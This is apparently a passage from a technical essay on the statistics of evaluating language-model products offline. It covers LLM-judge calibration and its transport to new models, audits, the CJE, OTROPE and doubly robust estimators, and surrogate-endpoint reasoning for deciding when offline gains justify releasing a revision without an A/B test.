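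Both repairs also require the company to know that length matters. If B's replies fail because they name menus that don't exist, and neither the judge nor the features capture this, both repairs leave the error in place. The company then needs labels for B's replies to discover the problem.

### What an audit can detect

Landesberg and Narayan propose checking transport directly. The company labels a random sample of B's replies, subtracts the calibrated prediction from each label, and tests whether the average residual is zero. If the average differs significantly from zero, the company refits the calibration with B's labels or declines to report a value for B. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.

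For the support company, the true average residual is −5.8 points and individual residuals have a standard deviation, σ, of 48.5 points. With n labels, the chance that a test at the 5% level detects a failure of size Δ is about

Φ(|Δ| × √n / σ − 1.96)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Labels from B | Chance of detecting the failure | Standard error of B's value from these labels alone |
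|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 10.9 points |
| 50 | 14% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 22% | 4.9 |
| 200 | 40% | 3.4 |
| 540 | 80% | 2.1 |

With 100 labels, the audit misses the faulty calibration nearly four times out of five. If the company audits four models at once and, like Landesberg and Narayan, tightens the threshold to 1.25% to allow for this, the chance of catching it falls to about 10%.

Once the company has enough labels for a reliable audit, it hardly needs the calibration. It can use the 540 labels that give the audit 80% power to estimate B's value directly, to within about four points. A better judge doesn't help much. It reduces the noise in the residuals, but it also reduces the failure to 3.1 points, which would take about 980 labels to detect.

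A pass should therefore depend on the interval around the average residual. In an example that Landesberg and Narayan published with their software, an audit with 48 labels passed with an average error of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. That result is compatible with an error of five points, although their benchmark is meant to detect differences as small as two. A stricter rule would set the largest tolerable error in advance and pass the calibration only if the whole interval lies within that limit. For the support company, a tolerance of three points would require at least 1,000 labels from B.

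The company can also use the audit labels to correct the estimate by adding their average residual to B's calibrated value. The result is unbiased whether or not the calibration holds for B. With 100 labels, it has a standard error of 4.9 points, less than the 5.8-point bias it removes. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but prefer to refit the calibration, because adding a constant corrects only the average.

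The current version of the *CJE* software is more cautious than the published example. It can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, and it marks an estimate as "borrowed calibration" if the policy has no labels of its own. Its documentation advises anyone comparing only a few policies to label a random sample of replies from each, ideally at least 20. In an invented example in the documentation, the model in production has ten labels and a 95% interval from 0.696 to 0.876. The candidate has no labels, yet its interval is narrower, from 0.766 to 0.882, because the calculation leaves out the risk that the calibration does not hold for the candidate.

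The software also reports the size of transport failure that would erase the difference between two policies. In that example the candidate leads by 0.038, so an error of that size would erase the lead. The calibrated estimates for the two support models differ by only 0.2 points, so almost any failure could change their order. A company can calculate this threshold without new labels and use it to determine how precise its audit has to be.

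Another check that needs no labels measures the share of the candidate's scores that lie outside the range of the labelled ones. Monotone regression predicts one constant outcome above the highest labelled score and another below the lowest, with no evidence about replies in either region. Landesberg and Narayan set a default limit of 5% for this share. The support judge would pass this check easily, because A's labels include both passes and fails.

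### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark is the most detailed test of calibration across several language models. It began with 5,000 first-turn English prompts from Chatbot Arena, and 4,961 remained after they removed those with missing or unreliable token probabilities. Five policies answered every prompt:

| Policy | Model and instructions |
|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt; source of the logs and the calibration |
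| Clone | The same model and prompt with a different random seed |
| Premium | The larger Llama 3.1 405B with the standard prompt |
| Changed prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, told to imagine parallel universes and choose the reply that most improves the user's life |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead the user |

GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels at about 16 times the cost. Both used the same grading instructions and scored replies from 0 to 100. The researchers tested 13 estimators on samples of 500 to about 5,000 prompts, with 5% to 100% of the labels, and repeated each combination 50 times.

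| Estimator | Pairs of policies in the right order | Best policy identified | 95% intervals containing the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge average | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0% |
| Calibrated score | 91.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| Calibrated score with reply length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 95.6% |
| Doubly robust, with reply length | 94.1% | 87.7% | 99.3% |
| Stabilised importance weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 99.1% |

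The interval figures for the two calibrated estimators come from a corrected rerun reported in the *CJE* documentation. The weighted estimator's intervals nearly always contain the reference value because they are very wide. The estimator ranks policies no better than chance, which the coverage-limited precision bound explains.

Calibration helped most with the intervals. An ordinary interval treats the calibration curve as known, even though the curve may have been fitted to only a few dozen labels. With 1,000 prompts and 5% of the labels, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the variance, and intervals that ignored it contained the reference value only 21% of the time. The recommended procedure resamples the prompts 2,000 times and refits the curve each time. It also adds the average residual on labelled replies, computed with curves that were not fitted to those replies. In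 the same setting, its intervals contained the reference value 95% of the time.

The gain in ranking was smaller, and most of it came from adding length. A calibration that uses only the score can reorder the policies' averages only if it curves or slopes downwards, because an upward-sloping straight line preserves their order. Adding length can reorder them because two policies with the same average score may write replies of different lengths. However, adding length also slightly raised the typical error in the estimated values, from 0.022 to 0.026.

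The ranking figures are easier to achieve than they look. Four of the ten pairs involve the deliberately unhelpful policy. If an estimator always got those four right, an overall accuracy of 90.9% would mean 85% on the other six pairs, and 94.4% would mean 91%. One of those six compares the base with its clone, which has the same true value, so the "right" order depends only on chance differences in their replies. The remaining five pairs contain only three distinct comparisons: base against premium, base against changed prompt, and premium against changed prompt. Landesberg and Narayan's headline accuracy of 99%, which is for all the prompts and 5% of the labels, has the same limitation.

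The doubly robust result is weak evidence about the second repair above. In this benchmark, the estimator weighted the difference between two fits of the same calibration, one using all the labels and one leaving some out, rather than the difference between labels and predictions. If the calibration is wrong for a new policy, both fits are wrong in much the same way, so the difference between them captures little of the error that the correction is meant to remove.

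The audit passed the clone, premium and changed-prompt policies and failed the unhelpful one, whose replies GPT-5 scored 0.31 lower on average than the calibration predicted. The unhelpful policy's estimated value was far too high, though it still ranked last. About 20 labels would be enough to detect an error that large 80% of the time, even for an outcome as noisy as ticket resolution. The benchmark therefore shows that the audit catches a model told to mislead users, but does not test whether it would catch an error of a few points in a plausible candidate. The interval figures exclude the unhelpful policy, so they describe only policies for which transport roughly held.

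The documentation of *CJE* calls the benchmark "not human validation" because the labels came from GPT-5, not people. Predicting a stronger OpenAI model's score with a cheap OpenAI model under the same instructions is probably easier than predicting with a judge whether a customer's problem stays solved, since the two models may well favor the same kinds of responses when customers don't.

The documentation also reports a test with physicians' labels on 29,511 records from the medical benchmark HealthBench. Two judges overstated the share of records that most physicians graded positively, by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. Calibration with 5% of the labels brought the estimates to within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the result from all the labels. This was a single retrospective run that calibrated and evaluated on the same pool of records, so it supports correction with human labels but doesn't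 test whether the correction holds for a new model.

### A model that judged its own code

Landesberg and Narayan also ran a test with objective outcomes. Five policies wrote solutions to 257 programming problems from the MBPP benchmark, and unit tests determined whether each solution worked. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, estimated the probability that each solution would pass. The researchers calibrated these estimates on GPT-4o with a standard prompt and audited the other four policies. Two versions of GPT-4o with different prompts passed, and two policies failed:

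| Policy | Solutions that passed the unit tests | Average residual | Pass rate implied by the calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 87.4% | – | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, the judge's own model | 80.9% | −6.5 points | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −28.0 | 84.0% |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the result in the second row to a judge grading its own model's work, and advise against this without an audit. The last column suggests another explanation. The calibration assigned GPT-4o-mini the same pass rate as GPT-4o, as it would if the judge's estimates carried almost no information about whether code worked. The judge's Youden's J on code was only 0.05. An equally uninformative judge from any model would have failed in the same way. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a second judge of similar quality to grade the same solutions.

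The two policies that passed the audit are weak evidence for the same reason. Their true pass rates were 87.2% and 87.4%, so a constant prediction of 87.4% would have passed too. Calibration cut the error for these two policies by 32%, to 3.3 points, with 97 labels and by 70%, to 1.4 points, with 487. A simple average of the same number of GPT-4o's labels has similar standard errors, 3.4 and 1.5 points, so the calibration may have learned little more than GPT-4o's average. That would be the same pull towards the old model's value as in the support example, which is harmless only when the new model is equally good.

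### Weighting residuals by similarity

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, needs no list of relevant features, because it matches the old model's replies to the new model's in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together. It uses the resulting weights on the old model's residuals to correct the new model's average score:

V̂(OTROPE) = (1/N) Σⱼ Sⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢ(Yᵢ − Sᵢ)

The first sum covers N unlabelled replies from the new model. The second covers n labelled replies from the old model, with weights that add up to 1.

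The weights come from optimal transport, a mathematical theory of the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. (The name has nothing to do with whether a calibration transports.) Each new reply has to receive a mass of 1/N from the labelled replies, and moving mass costs more the further it travels. The method minimises the total cost

Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ × distance(i, j)

where Γᵢⱼ is the mass sent from labelled reply i to new reply j, and the weight wᵢ is all the mass that reply i sends out. Nothing limits how much a labelled reply can send, so the cheapest plan supplies each new reply entirely from its nearest labelled neighbour. A labelled reply's weight is then the share of new replies that are closer to it than to any other labelled reply. In practice, Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads each new reply's mass over several neighbours.

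In the support example, suppose the embedding places short replies near one another and long replies near one another. With 200 labels from A, the 40 long replies share 80% of the total weight, or 0.02 each, and the 160 short ones share 20%, or 0.00125 each. Long replies therefore count four times as much as they would under equal weights of 0.005, and short ones a quarter as much. These are the correct importance weights, and the estimate is 62%. But if the embedding captures only the ticket's topic, B's replies about refunds are matched with A's, 80% of which are short. The average residual then stays at A's +4 points, and the estimate is 80%, the same as with unweighted PPI.

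Xiang and colleagues make two main assumptions, which rule out the second case. The old model's labelled replies must cover the regions of the embedding space where the new model's replies lie, and the residual must depend on the embedding and change gradually across the space. If both hold, the estimate converges to the true value as the sample sizes grow. It also converges with poor weights if the judge's score is accurate for every reply, so the method is doubly robust in a similar sense to the estimators above.

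Convergence can be slow because one term in the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is roughly the number of directions in which the replies vary. With ten such directions, halving that term requires 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many labels. Xiang and colleagues therefore compress the embeddings before computing the weights, though this may discard the feature that matters.

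They tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score replies. The value to estimate was the new model's win rate against a pool of opponents, using human labels for other models. Groups of small language models supplied the scores. Combining their scores with learned weights gave these average errors, in percentage points, over ten repetitions:

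| New policy | Unweighted PPI | Doubly robust with estimated weights | OTROPE | DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers, mixed | 10.5 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.9 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 22.8 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every row, and the corrected small judges did better than a much larger uncorrected one. For GPT-4, PPI with a tuned weight had an error of 30.1 points, much worse than ordinary PPI. Tuning probably reduced the influence of weakly informative scores and left an estimate close to the old models' win rate.

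An error of 5 to 10 points is too large for many product decisions, including the six-point choice between A and B. The result can also depend heavily on the embedding. When Xiang and colleagues replaced it with counts of words and word pairs, the error for GPT-4 fell from 4.9 to 1.3 points with the learned combination of judges, but rose from 2.9 to 11.4 when the judges voted by majority. They interpret the test as evidence of robustness, because OTROPE remained the best or joint-best method in three of four settings. But a company with a single new model and no true value to check against couldn't tell how large its error was. The theorems show how fast the error shrinks, which is not enough to construct a confidence interval.

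### Learning the weights and the prediction together

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator that does come with confidence intervals. It is designed for cases where the available ratings come from different people, or cover different content, than the ones of interest. For example, a company may have safety ratings from young crowdworkers but want to know how older users of a health chatbot would rate its replies. Some raters may also have dropped out, perhaps because the material was upsetting.

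Their judge produces "persona" ratings by imitating a rater with given characteristics, such as an age and level of education. A statistical model, μ̂, then predicts the human rating from the persona rating, the rater's characteristics and an embedding of the conversation. The estimator averages these predictions over the target population and corrects them with weighted residuals:

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ μ̂ⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ αᵢ(Yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)

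Here j runs over the target cases, which have no human ratings, and i over the source cases. The weight α is 0 if the rater dropped out. Otherwise it is

α = (how common the case is in the target ÷ how common it is in the source) ÷ probability that the rater finishes

For the support company, the target would be B's replies and the source would be A's labelled replies. If every outcome were recorded, the weights would be 0.25 for short replies and 4 for long ones, as before. If half the outcomes for long replies were missing at random, the weight on each remaining one would rise to 8.

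The usual way to obtain α is to estimate the two parts separately and divide, but a small error in a small probability can then produce a huge weight. Guerdan and colleagues instead learn the weight directly, as the function β that minimises

E[C × β² in the source] − 2 × E[β in the target]

where C is 1 for a completed rating and 0 otherwise. For the support company with complete outcomes, this is

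0.8 × β(short)² + 0.2 × β(long)² − 2 × [0.2 × β(short) + 0.8 × β(long)]

which is smallest at β(short) = 0.25 and β(long) = 4. The procedure needs samples from both populations but no probabilities from either model. It is known as minimising a Riesz loss.

The intervals are valid only if the product of the weight error and the prediction error shrinks faster than 1/√N. Each error alone can shrink much more slowly. For example, both can shrink slightly faster than N^(−1/4). The persona rating is only one input to the prediction, so an uninformative judge makes good predictions harder to learn but doesn't by itself bias the result.

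Four assumptions matter most:

- People with the same recorded characteristics, rating content with the same recorded features, give the same distribution of ratings in the source and the target.
- Every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source.
- Every kind of rater and content has some chance of producing a completed rating.
- Among raters and content with the same recorded features, dropping out is unrelated to the rating.

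The first is the hardest to guarantee for a new language model. It plausibly holds given the full text of a reply, but the estimator uses a compressed embedding, which may omit whatever makes B's replies fail.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on one fully simulated dataset and two based on real conversations. For PRISM they used 1,000 conversations, with GPT-5's ratings standing in for human ones. For DICES they used 300 conversations with 25 human safety ratings each. They varied the difference between source and target, the drop-out rate and the quality of the persona ratings, which they usually created by adding controlled errors to the ratings treated as human. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, averaged across these conditions:

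| Method | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI with a tuned weight | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| PPI with a refitted prediction | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate estimates | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The two versions of PPI assume that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so their failure here is expected. The gap between the last two rows is more informative because it shows how much the results depend on how the weights are learned. On DICES, the better of those two methods still missed the true value 14% of the time, compared with the nominal 5%. Its coverage on both real-conversation datasets reached the nominal level only when the persona ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.65 or more. Actual judges on DICES had lower correlations, such as 0.43 for GPT-5 and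 0.23 for GPT-4o mini, and coverage was better with the more accurate judges.

These tests changed the raters and the conversation topics but did not change the model that wrote the replies. In DICES, for instance, each source conversation contained one type of harm, while each target conversation contained several. The estimator's mathematics also applies when the model changes, but the evidence that an embedding captures what matters about a new model's replies comes mainly from Xiang and colleagues' tests, where the errors were often large.

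### Which error each method removes

The table shows the methods applied to a comparison in which B is the new model. Here "measurement error" means only the difference between the score and the reference label, which may differ from the outcome.

| Method | Comparability error | Measurement error | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test with recorded outcomes | Removed by randomisation | Does not arise | Outcomes for A and B |
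| Importance weighting of A's logged outcomes | Removed if the log covers B's replies and the weights are correct | Does not arise | Outcomes for A |
| Importance weighting of A's logged scores | Removed under the same conditions | Remains | None |
| Replay with raw scores | Removed | Remains | None |
| Replay with reply values learned in a randomised experiment | Removed | Does not arise if the experiment records outcomes | Randomised outcomes for replies like B's |
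| Replay with a correction from B's labels | Removed | Removed | A random sample of B's replies |
| Replay with a calibration from A | Removed | Removed only if the calibration transports | Labels for A, and labels for B to audit it |
| Replay with A's residuals, weighted by known probabilities, OTROPE or Guerdan and colleagues' method | Removed | Removed if A's labels cover replies like B's and either the weights or the predictions are accurate | Labels for A |

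## Deciding whether offline gains justify a release

Once the support company has a trustworthy estimate of how much a revision changes its offline score, it must decide whether to release the revision without an A/B test. The revision could be a new prompt, a new retrieval method or a switch from model A to model B. Skipping the experiment saves a week or more, but it is safe only if revisions that raise the score also tend to raise the outcome. This may not hold even when the judge agrees with the outcome on most individual tickets.

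Suppose half of all tickets are easy and half are hard. The current version resolves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. It writes confidently about easy problems and cautiously about hard ones, and the judge passes only the confident replies. The judge's verdict therefore matches the outcome on 80% of tickets. An engineer then changes the prompt so that every reply sounds confident. The pass rate doubles from 50% to 100%, but the new version resolves no more tickets than the old one. If some customers with hard problems follow confident but wrong advice, and the resolution rate for hard tickets drops to 20%, the overall rate falls to 55%.

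The verdict predicted the outcome under the old prompt because both depended on the ticket's difficulty. The new prompt changed the verdict but not the difficulty.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers met this problem long before language models existed. A trial that counts deaths can take years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the growth of a tumour, and call it a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, argued for using the name only when a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. His working criterion is that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and that the treatment gives no further information about the outcome once the surrogate is known. For a product revision, the second part is

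P(Y | S, version) = P(Y | S)

Replies with the same score must resolve tickets equally often, whichever version wrote them. The confident prompt fails this condition because passing replies resolve 90% of their tickets before the change and 55% after it. Models A and B also fail it, because A's passing replies resolve 67.5% of their tickets and B's resolve about 62%.

A single trial rarely settles whether the criterion holds. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) asked whether the time until ovarian cancer progresses can stand in for survival. In two large trials, time to progression and survival had a correlation of 0.94 across patients, partly because a death from the disease counts as progression. The surrogate still failed the formal procedure, which also requires the treatment to have a significant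 effect on survival, because the p-value for that effect was 0.08. A trial also can't prove the central condition, that the treatment has no effect on survival after adjustment for the surrogate. If the adjusted effect isn't significant, the trial may have been too small to detect it.

### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) described what they called the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that several formal definitions of a surrogate do not rule out this paradox.

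The best-known case involves encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Patients who have many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors hoped the drugs would prevent deaths from arrhythmia. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death from arrhythmia on the drugs at 3.6 times the risk on placebo.

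Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways in which the paradox can arise. Each has a counterpart in customer support:

| Cause | Support example |
|---|---|
| The treatment also affects the outcome directly, in the opposite direction | A new version cites the right policy more often, but is so slow that customers give up |
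| Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome | Easy tickets get confident replies and also get resolved, so confidence looks helpful |
| The treatment improves the surrogate for some people and changes the outcome for others | A new version polishes its replies to easy tickets, which it resolved anyway, and makes more mistakes on hard ones |

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. With a pass-or-fail judge, they are:

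- Under either version, passed replies resolve tickets at least as often as failed ones.
- The new version passes at least as often as the old one.
- Among replies with the same verdict, the new version's resolve tickets at least as often as the old version's.

To see why these are enough, let p(s) be the share of a version's replies with verdict s, and r(s) the resolution rate for those replies. Then

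V(new) = Σ p_new(s) r_new(s) ≥ Σ p_new(s) r_old(s) ≥ Σ p_old(s) r_old(s) = V(old)

The first inequality follows from the third condition, and the second follows from the other two conditions. A company can check the pass rates offline, but checking the third condition requires outcomes for the new version, which the company won't have if it skips the experiment.

### Trial-level surrogacy

The company has a record of earlier revisions. If it ran both an offline evaluation and an A/B test on each one, it can check how well the offline results predicted the A/B results. Buyse and colleagues developed this approach for medicine. They estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint in each trial, then measure how closely the two effects correspond across trials. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues report that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele compared ways to assess the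 risk of a surrogate paradox and judged this one the most effective.

Schultzberg applies the idea to products built on language models, treating each revision as a trial. A revision's eval effect, τ_S, is the change it causes in the offline score, and its online effect, τ_Y, is the change it causes in the outcome. Trial-level surrogacy is the extent to which eval effects predict online effects across a class of revisions. A single past revision is not enough to measure it. In the ovarian cancer trials, the effect on survival was 0.65 times the effect on progression, but using that ratio to predict the next trial would assume it always holds.

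Trial-level surrogacy and Prentice's criterion are logically independent. Schultzberg proves this with two constructions. In the first, four kinds of revision are equally common:

| Eval effect | Change in outcome per point of score | Online effect |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

For example, the score might measure detail, and some revisions might reach customers who want more detail while others reach customers who find it confusing. Within each revision, the version affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's criterion holds. But the online effect is as likely to be bad as good, whether the eval effect is +1 or +2.

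In the second construction, each revision changes the average outcome by as much as it changes the average score, but among replies from the same version, a reply's score is unrelated to whether it helps. Replies from the better version therefore have better outcomes on average than equally scored replies from the other version, so Prentice's criterion fails for every revision. The eval effect still predicts the online effect perfectly.

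The support judge's verdicts had almost no correlation with B's outcomes, so they were useless for reducing the number of labels needed. As the second construction shows, the judge may still be useful for choosing between revisions. The deployer can find out only by checking the record of past revisions.

### Removing noise from the record

The record understates the relationship, because the company observes noisy estimates of both effects. Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented log of 200 revisions to a support agent:

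| | Eval effects | Online effects |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +0.5 points | +0.05 points |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance added by noise (the squared standard error) | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the estimates | 5 | 0.18 |

The covariance between the true effects is 0.465. If the evaluation and the A/B test use separate data, their errors are normally uncorrelated, so noise increases the variances but leaves the covariance unchanged. The squared correlation, R², therefore shrinks:

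True R² = 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

Observed R² = 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

A team that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful evaluation. Schultzberg's moment correction subtracts the average squared standard errors from the observed variances (5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09) and recalculates R². If sampling error produces an impossible result, such as a negative variance, the method replaces it with the nearest valid one.

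In 1,000 simulated logs of 200 revisions each, with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate of R² was 0.37 too low on average and the corrected estimate was 0.03 too high. The corrected estimate still had a typical error of 0.17, so its value from a single log could easily be 0.35 or 0.65. A team running one experiment a week would also need almost four years to test 200 revisions, and the early ones would concern models it no longer used.

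### A rule for shipping, rejecting and testing

Schultzberg turns the corrected figures into a decision rule by assuming that true eval and online effects follow a joint normal distribution. For a new revision with an observed eval effect of x, the predicted online effect is

m(x) = μ_Y + (C / A) × (x − μ_S)

where μ_S and μ_Y are the average eval and online effects, C is their covariance, and A is the variance of the true eval effects plus the squared standard error of the new estimate. The variance that remains around this prediction is

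v = (variance of the true online effects) − C² / A

The probability that the revision fails to improve the outcome is then Φ(−m(x) / √v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard error of one point for the new evaluation, A is 5, √v is 0.216 and m(x) is 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5). The company ships a revision if the probability that it fails to help is at most 10%, rejects it if the probability that it helps is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test:

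| Observed eval effect | Predicted online effect | Probability of no improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Reject |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The exact thresholds are +2.94 and −3.02 points. About 14% of revisions exceed the upper threshold and 6% fall below the lower one, so four in five still need an experiment. The revisions that ship raise the outcome by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.05 for all revisions. About 5% of shipped revisions fail to help, half the permitted rate, because most lie well above the threshold. Without any evaluation, 43% of revisions would fail to help.

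A stronger relationship lets the company skip more experiments:

| True R² | Ship above | Shipped | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 3% | Under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

A more precise evaluation also lowers the shipping threshold. At an R² of 0.6, halving the standard error to 0.5 points lowers it to +2.36, and doubling the standard error to 2 points raises it to +5.18. A longer record of past revisions cannot make up for a noisy evaluation of a new revision.

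Shafie Khorassani and colleagues developed an earlier, clinical version of this threshold. Their formula gives the smallest improvement in a surrogate that keeps the probability of harm below a chosen level, and they extend it to calculate separate thresholds for different groups of patients. A company could do the same for easy and hard tickets if it logged both effects for each group.

Schultzberg's guarantee assumes that the company knows the averages, variances and covariance, but in practice it has to estimate them from its log. In simulations with a 5% target, the failure rate (the share of shipped revisions that failed to help) averaged about 3%. But 20% of logs with 100 revisions produced a rule whose failure rate exceeded the target, as did 13% of logs with 200 and 6% of logs with 400. The highest failure rate from any log was 17%. A company has only one log and cannot tell whether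 the rule it produces exceeds the target.

Teams can also use up the safety margin by adjusting a revision until it just passes. Their releases then cluster at the threshold, where the risk is the full 10%. The rule also limits only how often a release fails to help, not how much damage a single bad release can do.

### When the judge treats the versions differently

The moment correction removes random noise but not a judge's bias. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions of every revision, its errors multiply every eval effect by the same factor, Youden's J, which leaves R² unchanged. If the team changes its judge or grading instructions partway through the log, that factor changes too, which usually weakens the measured relationship.

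The serious problem is a judge whose accuracy differs between the old version and the new one. Let p be the share of the new version's replies that are good. Then

reported effect = J × true effect + (change in sensitivity) × p − (change in specificity) × (1 − p)

where J describes the judge's accuracy on the old version. The formula accounts for Schultzberg's earlier example, in which a three-point drop in sensitivity turned a real gain of 2.0 points into an apparent loss. There J is 0.85 and p is 65%:

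reported effect = 0.85 × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25 points

If the company knew only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each changed by no more than three points between versions, a reported effect of −0.25 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. Human labels on replies from both versions would narrow this range by letting the company estimate the judge's accuracy on each version, but having the judge score more replies would not.

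In this example the rule would still protect the company, because +2.0 and −0.25 both lead to an A/B test. A judge that favours the new version is more dangerous. If its sensitivity rose by three points instead, the estimated gain would be 3.2 points for a revision with a true gain of 1.5, and the company would ship that revision despite about a 19% chance that it doesn't help. A new model is more likely than a small prompt change to write in a style that the judge scores differently, so this bias may mostly affect the most important decisions.

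### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. He excluded tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, which left 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what the article offered, without withholding the point to attract clicks. The online outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

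The corrected R² was only 0.023. Noise would have reduced a true R² by only about a third, so it does not explain the weak result. The threshold for shipping was 134 points, more than the largest change the scale allows, so all 183 changes would have gone to an A/B test.

The judge scored informativeness, but the outcome was clicks, which a headline can attract by withholding information. The weak relationship is unsurprising, so it does not show that a better-matched evaluation would fail. The result shows that the rule can detect a precise but irrelevant evaluation. It provides no evidence on how often shipped revisions would fail, because no revisions shipped and the data set aside to check those decisions went unused. The error rates above all come from calculations and simulations, not real releases.

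The 183 changes also covered ten kinds of edit, with 9 to 27 examples of each. Schultzberg found no clear relationship within any kind, but these groups were too small to rule one out.

### Are future revisions like past ones?

The rule depends most on the assumption that the next revision comes from the same population as those in the log. Prentice warned that a surrogate's suitability depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when the drugs being compared lower blood pressure, but probably not when they lower cholesterol.

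A substitute outcome that works for existing treatments may not work for a new kind. Checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, an article in the medical journal JAMA, reports a correlation of only 0.42 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.81) between the drugs' effects on one substitute for overall survival and their effects on survival itself. The article suggests that the time until a cancer progresses does not reflect the drugs' longer-term benefits.

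Mixing different kinds of revision in one log can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Suppose minor revisions change both the score and the outcome by −3 units on average, and major ones change both by +3, while within each group the two effects are unrelated and have a variance of 1. The pooled R² is 0.81 because the change in score indicates which group a revision belongs to, but that doesn't help a deployer choose between two major revisions. Comparisons of benchmarks across very different models have the same weakness. They can rank a strong model above a weak one and still be of little use for judging a small change to either.

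A more realistic simulation pooled prompt changes (R² = 0.72) with model swaps (R² = 0.02), giving a combined R² of 0.27. With a 5% target, the pooled rule shipped 9.8% of the model swaps, and 10.6% of those failed to help. A rule based on model swaps alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every swap to an A/B test. The support company's choice between A and B is a model swap, so a log of successful prompt changes would be a poor reason to skip the A/B test.

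Schultzberg recommends defining the classes before estimating anything, then testing whether the relationship has the same slope in each and whether it predicts revisions left out of the fit. These checks can detect only differences that the company has thought to record. He also simulated other departures from the model, with logs of 200 revisions and a 10% target:

| What goes wrong | True R² | Estimated R² | Revisions shipped | Shipped revisions that fail to help |
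|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.61 | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| Reported standard errors are 20% too small | 0.60 | 0.34 | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 31.1% | 11.6% |
| One revision in five belongs to a hidden group with a weak relationship | 0.33 | 0.34 | 3.9% | 26.2% |

Understated standard errors make the rule too cautious, while correlated errors make it too permissive. Errors can easily become correlated if a team uses the same customer sessions to calculate the score and the outcome. The hidden group does the most damage, even though the estimate of R² in that simulation is almost exactly right and the next revision comes from the same mixed population as the log. The rule fails there because it assumes a normal distribution. A single average relationship does not describe the revisions with large eval effects, which are the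 ones that ship.

Real logs may also leave out revisions that looked bad offline. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a team ran A/B tests only on revisions with above-average eval results. This left so little variation in the estimated eval effects that the correction subtracted nearly all of it as noise, and a true R² of 0.6 came out as 1. A company can correct for this if it knows exactly how it screened the revisions, but many informal screens leave no record.

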